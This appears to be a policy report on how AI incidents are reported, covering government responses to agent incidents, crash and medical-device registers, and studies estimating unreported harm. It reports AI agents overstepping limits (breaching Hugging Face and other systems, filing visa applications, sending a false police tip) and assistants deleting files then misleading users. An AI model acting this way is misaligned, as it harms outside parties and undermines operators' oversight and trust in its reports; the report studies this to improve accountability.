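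### How officials reacted

On October 9, within hours of Anthropic's notice, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded by announcing that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Axios. Only ten days earlier, at the launch of the accord, the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

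Unlike SB 53, the task force's demand has almost no threshold, because the statement does not define an incident, require any harm or set a standard for the cause. Read literally, it would cover every wrong answer a chatbot gives. Curi and colleagues note that the statement also didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. The task force made the demand before it had a process for receiving the reports, and a few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design one.

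The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their guidance is much more precise than the task force's statement. It describes a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions are the main cause.

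The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can report both kinds of event to the three agencies. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the root cause before they put a system back into use.

By this definition, the Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like one. Whether the police tip qualifies is less certain. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or make purchases, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted by Bot Mutiny (2026), a site that covers AI misbehaviour. The model may therefore not have broken any limit. An embarrassing event might fall outside the definition because the company wrote loose instructions.

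The invented case of the 19-year-old in Portugal also falls outside it, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice has usually not escaped anyone's control. The federal guidance and OpenAI's proposal for California would both bring in more reports about agents that overstep their limits, but neither would help a patient harmed by a chatbot in an ordinary conversation.

The EU's AI Office used its new powers to request information from developers of advanced models, and the Commission confirmed a first round of requests on August 29. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an earlier Anthropic disclosure about unauthorised access to three outside organisations.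 Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but the other accounts describe only requests for information.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). More than a year after the reporting duty began to apply, the Commission still had to ask how many incidents had happened. It also asked where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

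### How the public found out

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already required reporting, GovAI infers that the rules have important gaps.

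The table lists five incidents with known dates. The German case comes from Mission Local, and the January case from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model enters an outside system during a test | January | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | September | Reuters |
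| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | By mid-July | July 16; link to OpenAI on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | October 9 | Anthropic and the police |
| Anthropic model submits visa applications | May and August | October 9 | State Department official, through Axios |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own report on August 4 after an Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that Google waited almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

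These examples support GovAI's diagnosis, but the lack of public information doesn't prove that regulators knew nothing. Mandatory reports in California and the EU are mostly confidential, so the public would probably have learned little from them even if the companies had been required to report every incident and had done so. In the Hugging Face case, however, California's officials said that the law required no report, and the EU's regulator found what it had received inadequate.

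GovAI recommends that mandatory rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules about which data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent to its operator. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it days before OpenAI identified the agent as its own. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Under its proposals, developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried out the repairs and that other companies learned from the failure.

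### The case for company discretion

Defenders of narrow rules can point out that OpenAI disclosed far more than the brief, confidential report that SB 53 would have required. It published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Anthropic told the agencies involved about its cases and briefed the White House, though it probably had no legal duty to do so.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a law should address demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, especially while the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. California's emergency office says the state never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Officials who received reports of all of them might miss the few that mattered. Companies may also have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic, for example, left out the names of organisations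 whose systems had weaknesses.

Discretion also covers timing and scope, which weakens this case. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. After discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its internal investigation. Anthropic considered the impact of the false murder tip minimal, while the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

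Arnold and Llerena note that voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because those companies attract more scrutiny than ones that say less. A detailed report can become evidence against the company in court. The White House task force seems to have accepted part of this argument. In November it urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

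Even opponents of broad mandates could accept a short compulsory notice with details to follow. Arnold and Llerena suggest something like this for cases where full reporting would interfere with repairs. They would keep narrow definitions for the most burdensome disclosures and use a wider one for brief reports. Companies would have to notify the government but would still have time to investigate.

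### What two cases cannot measure

The Hugging Face breach shows that a threshold can exclude an event that many people thought serious. OpenAI itself called the breach unprecedented, but California's officials said it didn't qualify. The visa case is weaker evidence of a bad threshold, because the harm was slight and a reasonable law might exclude it. It is better evidence about detection, because the first application went unreported for about five months even though the company that eventually disclosed it had the logs.

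Neither case shows how many other incidents go unreported. Both became public only because someone with access to the evidence looked for it and chose to disclose it.

Anthropic's searches suggest that the number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly a company looks. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across a fourth case, by then about seven months old, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The wider search is reassuring about Anthropic's worst cases, but it provides no evidence about companies that have not looked as hard.

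KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers didn't mean they had no similar incidents. Within months, incidents at Google and Meta became public. Ranking AI companies by their disclosed incidents would therefore be misleading, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results can easily look worse than one that never checks.

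## Official registers: vehicle crashes and medical devices involving AI

Two US agencies run registers in which companies must report incidents and the public can read the individual reports. Most of the new AI laws do not create such registers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports about medical devices for decades, and some of those devices now contain AI.

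### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA requires reports from the manufacturers and operators named in the order, of which there were 106 in May 2026. Car owners have no duty to report, though anyone can send the agency a complaint through a separate channel.

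Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is reportable only if the system was engaged during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. An attempt to engage the system counts, even if it failed. Without the 30-second window, a company could omit a crash in which the system returned control to the driver two seconds before impact.

A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle had to be towed. Companies report less serious automated-driving crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

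The causal standard is very low, because the system only has to have been engaged. If a driver runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash can be reportable even though the robotaxi did nothing wrong. The company doesn't have to verify the facts either, because it has "notice" of a crash as soon as it learns of an allegation from a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and that checking them first would cause delay.

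### What changed in June 2025

The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. The table compares it with the previous version, using NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor automated-driving crashes | All reportable | Damage over $1,000, or the company's vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |
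| Deadline for deaths, hospital cases and vulnerable road users | One day | Five days |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Months without a crash | Company files a report anyway | No report |

NHTSA designed the damage threshold to filter out many of the crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. The agency says reports of "fender benders" rarely helped its investigations.

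Some of these changes affect the number of filings without affecting the number of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, narrowed 3,773 automated-driving filings (2021 to August 2026) to 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads with the system engaged. About 360 of the discarded filings described a crash that another filing already covered, often because two companies, such as Cruise and General Motors, had both reported it. A count of raw filings would therefore have fallen in 2025 even if the number of crashes had stayed the same.

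### Monthly counts before and after

Mengesha and colleagues found 537 automated-driving incidents in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most involving property damage rather than injury. In the NHTSA analysis *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 495 light-vehicle crashes in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. The two counts use slightly different filters. Adjusting for this difference and combining them gives rough monthly averages of 45 incidents in 2024, 78 in the first half of 2025 and 92 in the second half.

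The count kept growing after the threshold came in, but more slowly. The threshold may still have lowered the count, because the vehicles were also driving much more. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the United States in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On those figures, incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4.

It is barely possible that the new threshold explains all of that fall. If the rate had stayed at 9.4, NHTSA would have received reports of about 740 more incidents in 2025 than it did. To account for all of them, the threshold would have had to remove 57% of the incidents in the second half of the year. In Wiacek's data for July 2021 to June 2025, 63% of light-vehicle crashes involved another vehicle hitting the automated one from behind, sideswiping it while going the same way or backing into it. Nearly all crashes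 of these kinds would have had to be too minor to report.

Jang's figures suggest the real effect was much smaller. If the threshold had removed more than half of all crashes, all of them minor, the share of the remaining crashes with at least a minor injury or an air bag deployment should have more than doubled. It rose from 12.4% in 2021–2024 to 13.3% from January 2025 to August 2026. The new rule therefore probably explains only a modest part of the fall in the rate. It might explain more, because the later period includes a few months under the old rules, and any simultaneous fall in injuries would hide some of the threshold's effect.

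Vehicles without a safety driver also rose from 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 to 89% in early 2025, which affects how often vehicles are towed. Across Jang's data, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle did in 159, even though the automated vehicle is usually the one hit while standing still. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Such a tow makes a crash reportable within five days, so many minor crashes get past the $1,000 filter. The share of crashes that looked serious only because of a tow rose from 17% to 37% between the two periods. Someone who used tows to measure severity would wrongly conclude that crashes had become much worse.

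NHTSA has also started classifying crashes by the system that was engaged. It says companies sometimes confused the two kinds of system in earlier reports. The old and new data are in separate files with different fields.

Dropping the tow-away trigger for Level 2 systems should have reduced the number of reports, but NHTSA still expects about 3,704 a year, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. The estimate allows for growth in the number of cars with these systems. It is not comparable with totals from before June 2025, which included crashes that led only to a tow.

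### How firm the mileage figures are

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, so the incident rate depends on estimated mileage. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues scaled Waymo's published totals up to the whole industry. They averaged two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using only the 49% figure would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 incidents per million miles, and using only the 68% figure would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the rate fell, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

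A rate can also hide large differences between places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles. The overall rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles, but it was about 2.9 in Phoenix and 7.0 in San Francisco. The city rates are rough because the paper estimated each city's recent miles from its share of Waymo's all-time mileage. Still, a company that moved its vehicles from Phoenix to San Francisco might report more crashes without changing its software.

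Several groups asked NHTSA to change its reporting requirements, but the agency declined to add mileage or near misses because of the extra work for companies. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the order was built for monitoring incidents, which is a different task from comparing the safety of systems. The agency's choice is reasonable for finding defects, since one clear report can be enough to start an investigation. But NHTSA expects about 5,425 automated-driving crash reports a year over the next three years, more than five times the 2025 total, and without official mileage people will have little to judge that number against.

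### Companies that detect more crashes report more

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Robotaxis carry many sensors and usually send data to their operator, so the operator can learn of a crash almost at once. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some send their manufacturer little or no data about a crash. The manufacturer may then hear about the crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

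NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. The agency also cautions against assuming that the data are statistically representative. Suppose two manufacturers make equally safe cars and each has 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other learns of 20. The first will look more than four times as dangerous because it monitors its cars better.

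A carmaker may not learn of a fatal crash until weeks after it happens. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit information about crashes.

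Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to identify and report crashes. The order currently requires a company to act on crashes it hears about, but not to look for them. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it covers information from any source. The agency also checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies have missed. These checks help find deaths, which usually leave a police record, but probably help much less with a minor injury in a private car whose owner never mentions the system.

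Even when a crash is in the register, the company supplies the description. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts and compared its answers with the form's other fields. In at least 18% of the crashes where an air bag deployed, the account never mentioned it. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model reached that conclusion from the companies' accounts in only seven. The model may have misread some accounts. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the account confidential, which Consumer Reports says should rarely happen for crashes on public roads.

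### How the FDA's register works

The FDA's database for medical devices is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of 14 years of MAUDE data, manufacturers, distributors and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report to it, and health professionals, patients and consumers may do so voluntarily.

Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This is a low bar, because the information only has to suggest a possible link. The manufacturer must report even if the user made a mistake, whereas under the EU's draft guidance on the AI Act, a user's mistake could remove the duty to report. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely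 to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The FDA's MAUDE database therefore includes some near misses, which neither NHTSA's order nor the AI Act requires companies to report.

When the causal standard is low, a report provides little evidence of the cause. The TruDi Navigation System, which assists surgeons during sinus operations, had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

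The increase is large enough to deserve an investigation, but surgeons may also have used the device more often or become more willing to report problems. In Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That fairly describes what MAUDE can establish, but it doesn't show that the AI was harmless. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify their claims.

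### What studies of AI devices have found

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of AI devices in MAUDE. It covers reports on devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023, and its published dataset includes 823 of those devices. According to StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, two devices accounted for most of the reports. StarFish also searched MAUDE and found entries for very few of the AI devices on the FDA's list.

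A total dominated by two products is almost no guide to AI devices in general. If one of the two left the market, the count could fall sharply even if nothing changed about the hundreds of other devices. A lack of reports also does not show that those other devices are safe.

Babic and colleagues also found much of the data missing and some columns entirely empty. Where reporters had filled in a field, the information was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing about what they consider the most important risks of AI devices, such as whether the patients in a model's training and test data resembled those it was later used on. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that under-reporting makes it impossible to tell from MAUDE how common any type of event is.

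The codes for device problems don't separate AI from other software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports up to August 2024 into 27 broad categories of problem, with a single category for all software. A researcher who wants to know whether a model made a bad prediction has to read the written description, and the reporter may not have mentioned it.

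### Why a wrong prediction is hard to report

When an infusion pump breaks, it stops or delivers the wrong dose, and an engineer can usually inspect it afterwards. The reporting form suits such failures, since it asks for the device, manufacturer and date, and whether there was a malfunction, injury or death.

An AI model can give a wrong answer while working as its maker said it would. Suppose a device that looks for cancer on scans has a stated sensitivity of 85%, meaning it finds 85 of every 100 cancers. The other 15 patients get a wrong result even though the device has not malfunctioned. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, the device might find only 75 of every 100 cancers. Ten more of every 100 patients with cancer are then harmed, but each missed cancer looks like one of the 15 expected misses. StarFish points out that the problem may become visible only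 when someone adds up many cases.

Doctors may not know about individual errors, because a missed cancer can take months or years to be discovered. By then the doctor may blame the scan or their own judgement, and the hospital may have installed a new version of the software. A better record would include the software version, the input, the model's output and how often the device had been right on similar patients. A single doctor can't supply that rate, but a manufacturer or a large hospital could calculate it regularly.

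Recalls suggest that wrong results are a common problem. TechTarget describes a study that matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, 109 of which were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Some of these errors may have come from faulty hardware rather than a model. A recall concerns a whole product, so a company can base one on its own tests or on a pattern across many patients, without proving that the device failed in a particular case.

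### The test case

NHTSA's order doesn't cover a chatbot's medical advice. The FDA accepts voluntary reports from consumers, but MAUDE is for medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for medical use would probably not count as one. The result could be different if the 19-year-old had used an FDA-authorised epilepsy app that was also sold in the United States. The mother's screenshots and a hospital record would probably be enough to "reasonably suggest" that the app may have contributed to the seizure. If the injury was serious, the manufacturer would then have 30 days to report it, and would not first have to prove that the patient would have been well without the app.

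## Studies that compare incident counts with other measures of harm

Most AI harms have no official register like those for crashes and medical devices, so researchers who want to check a public incident database have also used other sources, including companies' usage data, fraud complaints, engineers' records and social media posts. Each of these misses some harm too, and some measure things the databases were not designed to count.

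### Mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID with California's mandatory collision reports from self-driving tests. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. A database built from news stories will be smaller, but if it covered a steady share of collisions, its count would rise and fall with the state's.

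The monthly counts were barely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Because news coverage takes time, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The strongest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199 and could easily have been due to chance.

They also used rules to assign each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They searched each series statistically for lasting changes and found three in the AIID's and five in the state's, of which only two coincided.

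The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID because its self-driving incidents appear to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, neither of which belongs in the state's reports. Abraham and colleagues exclude these only in a later step. They also give the overlap as 85 months, although their dates span 74, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A comparison limited to driverless tests in California might show closer agreement.

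The articles behind the AIID's entries were more informative than the incident count. The researchers used them to identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, Cruise's deployment by June 2022 and Cruise's exit after a crash in October 2023. But they had already seen the state's figures, so their result doesn't show that experts would do as well with an unfamiliar technology.

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which there was no official record to compare. To estimate how much people used deepfake tools, they counted the "stars" that programmers had given eight software projects on GitHub. After adjusting for this and for Google searches, they found a lasting rise in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The result held up under many settings, but it could still be inaccurate because stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how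 many people it harmed.

### Company usage data

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to read each AIID entry, identify US cases of self-harm linked to chatbots, and estimate how many instances of harm each entry represented. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of that increase. One concerns chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues don't say how much of the range comes from each entry.

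The OpenAI statement is almost certainly *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Çelebi (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that this meant over a million people a week.

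That figure describes what users wrote but not how ChatGPT replied, so it includes both users whom the chatbot directed to a crisis line and users whom it encouraged. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the result considerably. Its detection system has to tolerate false positives, and the company compares it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

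In this search, then, one "incident" could be a death, a safety test in which nobody was hurt, or a statistic about a million people's conversations. The growth rate depends entirely on which of these a reader counts:

| What is counted in the AIID | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Cases of individual people | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harms estimated by the language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000- to 55,000-fold |

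The problem extends beyond self-harm to investment scams that used deepfakes. For these, the same method found 21 entries in 2025, representing between 23 and 970,166 victims. That range is too wide to show whether there were a handful of cases or a national problem.

Mengesha and colleagues did not rely on these totals for their main estimate, in which harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. They built it mostly from usage data, in four steps:

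1. They collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled the gaps with straight lines.
2. They assumed that 18% of those users were in the United States, then scaled the result up to cover other chatbots according to ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
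3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every week of both years.
4. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October.

The third step uses the same percentage throughout, so the estimated tripling of conversations about self-harm reflects only growth in chatbot use. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, the estimate would not include the additional conversations.

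The rates in the fourth step are a bigger weakness. They come from tests for which OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to produce bad answers, and the company says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high.

The trend is more reliable than the totals. If the true rate of bad replies was a tenth of the test rate in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and harm would still have grown 1.7-fold. But the trend is reliable only if the tests correctly measure how much the chatbots improved, and the evidence on that is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, its October update cut the rate of bad replies about suicide and self-harm from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI estimated a similar drop, 65%, in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found only 52% fewer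 undesired answers, while Mengesha and colleagues reported a drop from 60% to 8%, or 87%.

A rough recalculation using the clinicians' figure for the last three months of 2025 would raise that year's total from 4 million to about 5 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by about a third instead of nearly half.

All of this depends on figures from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders can't check them against the original conversations. OpenAI also chose what to measure. Its update covers self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and emergencies such as psychosis and mania. The seizure in the test case, which followed bad advice about a medicine, would not fall into any of these categories.

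### Complaints and surveys of victims

For fraud, Mengesha and colleagues were able to compare the AIID with official complaints. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from 48,000 the year before. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The AIID has only 21 entries on deepfake investment scams for that year, although one entry can cover many victims.

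The complaints are incomplete too. The FBI first devoted a section of its annual report to AI in 2025. Some victims never learn that AI was involved, and many don't complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite Federal Trade Commission research that found only about 4.8% of people defrauded in mass-market scams complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

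If that 4.8% rate applied here, the 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. The estimate is loose because the surveys behind the rate date from 2005 to 2017 and covered consumer fraud in general. People who lose their savings to a fake investment may complain more often than people who overpay for a useless diet pill, or less often, out of shame. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether the scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt.

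Unlike the other measures, surveys can reach people who never told anyone in authority about a harm. But the recent AI surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite mainly cover use. In one from October 2025, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. That helps estimate exposure, but a survey of harm would also need questions about what went wrong and whom the person told.

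### Human reports against automated monitors

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a company can rely on its own software, rather than complaints, to detect failures. The two lead authors were interns at Microsoft, and the team examined records of incidents in the company's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. These are mostly technical failures such as slow responses, failed deployments and faulty output, and few would count as harm in a public database.

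Sidhu and colleagues cite the finding that people reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. Automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

Part of the difference may be temporary. Chen and colleagues found that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. But some failures are inherently hard for a monitor to detect. Software can easily detect that a service has stopped responding, but when a model gives a fluent, wrong answer, the service appears to be working, and often a user notices the problem. Such invalid output made up 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers examined in detail.

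The reports from people were also more accurate. For the generative AI services, 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. That is about 25 false alarms from people and 68 from monitors for every 1,000 recorded incidents. However, these people were engineers and cloud customers, who know more about software than most of the public.

Human-reported incidents took more work to handle. Staff resolved them more slowly and had to reassign 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the incidents that monitors detected. A monitor's alert often names the failing service and links to instructions for fixing it, which a customer's complaint rarely does.

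The study can't show how many failures both people and monitors missed, because those failures left no record. The 38.3% is a share of known incidents at one company. Still, the study suggests that a reporting system that relied only on automatic detection would have missed many of those incidents or found them later.

### Social media against the news

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) instead of press reports. They looked for posts by people whose AI systems had disobeyed or deceived them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they collected about 3.4 million posts that matched their search terms and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

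A language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the evidence it contained. The researchers told it to mark down jokes, adverts and ordinary errors, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, they had 698 incidents.

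The researchers checked the model's scoring mainly by having two human experts rate 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and the model scored 0.77 with their consensus. The researchers had picked this model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, so the 0.77 is probably a little high.

This check shows that the model applies the scoring rules much as an expert would, but it can't show that the posts are true, because the experts and the model were given the same screenshots, which can be faked. A link to a shared chat is better evidence because it opens the conversation on the AI company's own site. Shaffer Shane and colleagues investigated the background of some incidents, but they list contacting the people who posted as a possible further step.

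Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum required, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents. The monthly total rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers acknowledge that the increase could reflect worse behaviour by AI systems, wider use of AI agents, or better documentation by the people posting.

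They report that the AIID contained only a small fraction of these incidents, but give no number in the main text. The gap is unsurprising, because journalists are unlikely to write about a coding assistant that deletes someone's files and then misleads the owner about it, especially if the files were backed up. The AIID's rules probably explain some of the gap too, since its editors treat first-hand posts as a last resort and require a harm or a near miss. Most of the harm in the 698 incidents was slight or easy to reverse. A fairer test of the database would count only the incidents that meet its definition.

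Social media is also a biased source. X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the study probably over-represents coding tools and under-represents AI in hospitals, schools and government offices. Employees may also have to keep failures at work confidential. Adding posts from X to a news-based database would therefore fill one gap in its coverage but do little about the others.

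### Estimating a total from two lists

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. It is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals: they catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. With lists of incidents, the overlap between the lists takes the place of the marks:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

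Suppose hospitals in a country record 60 injuries linked to chatbots, a complaints office records 40, and 20 injuries are on both lists. The hospitals recorded half of the office's cases. If they also recorded half of all the injuries, the total is 120 (60 × 40 ÷ 20). The two lists contain 80 different injuries, so about 40 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case any more or less likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor break this assumption because they probably share many of their news sources. Suppose a country has 1,000 injuries and newspapers cover 100 of them. Each database independently picks up 60 of those 100, and 36 are in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which is the number of injuries in the newspapers. The other 900 have no effect on the result. A researcher could easily mistake this estimate for the number of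 injuries in the country.

The self-harm cases from 2025 show how badly wrong the formula could be. The AIID had six individual cases and the OECD monitor had three. If all three were among the six, the formula would give a total of six, which would mean that the AIID had missed nobody.

Errors can also raise the estimate. If a researcher fails to match half of the 36 shared cases in the newspaper example because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate doubles to 200. The estimate also rises, though by less, if people who have complained to one office don't complain to another, because the overlap is then smaller than chance would produce.

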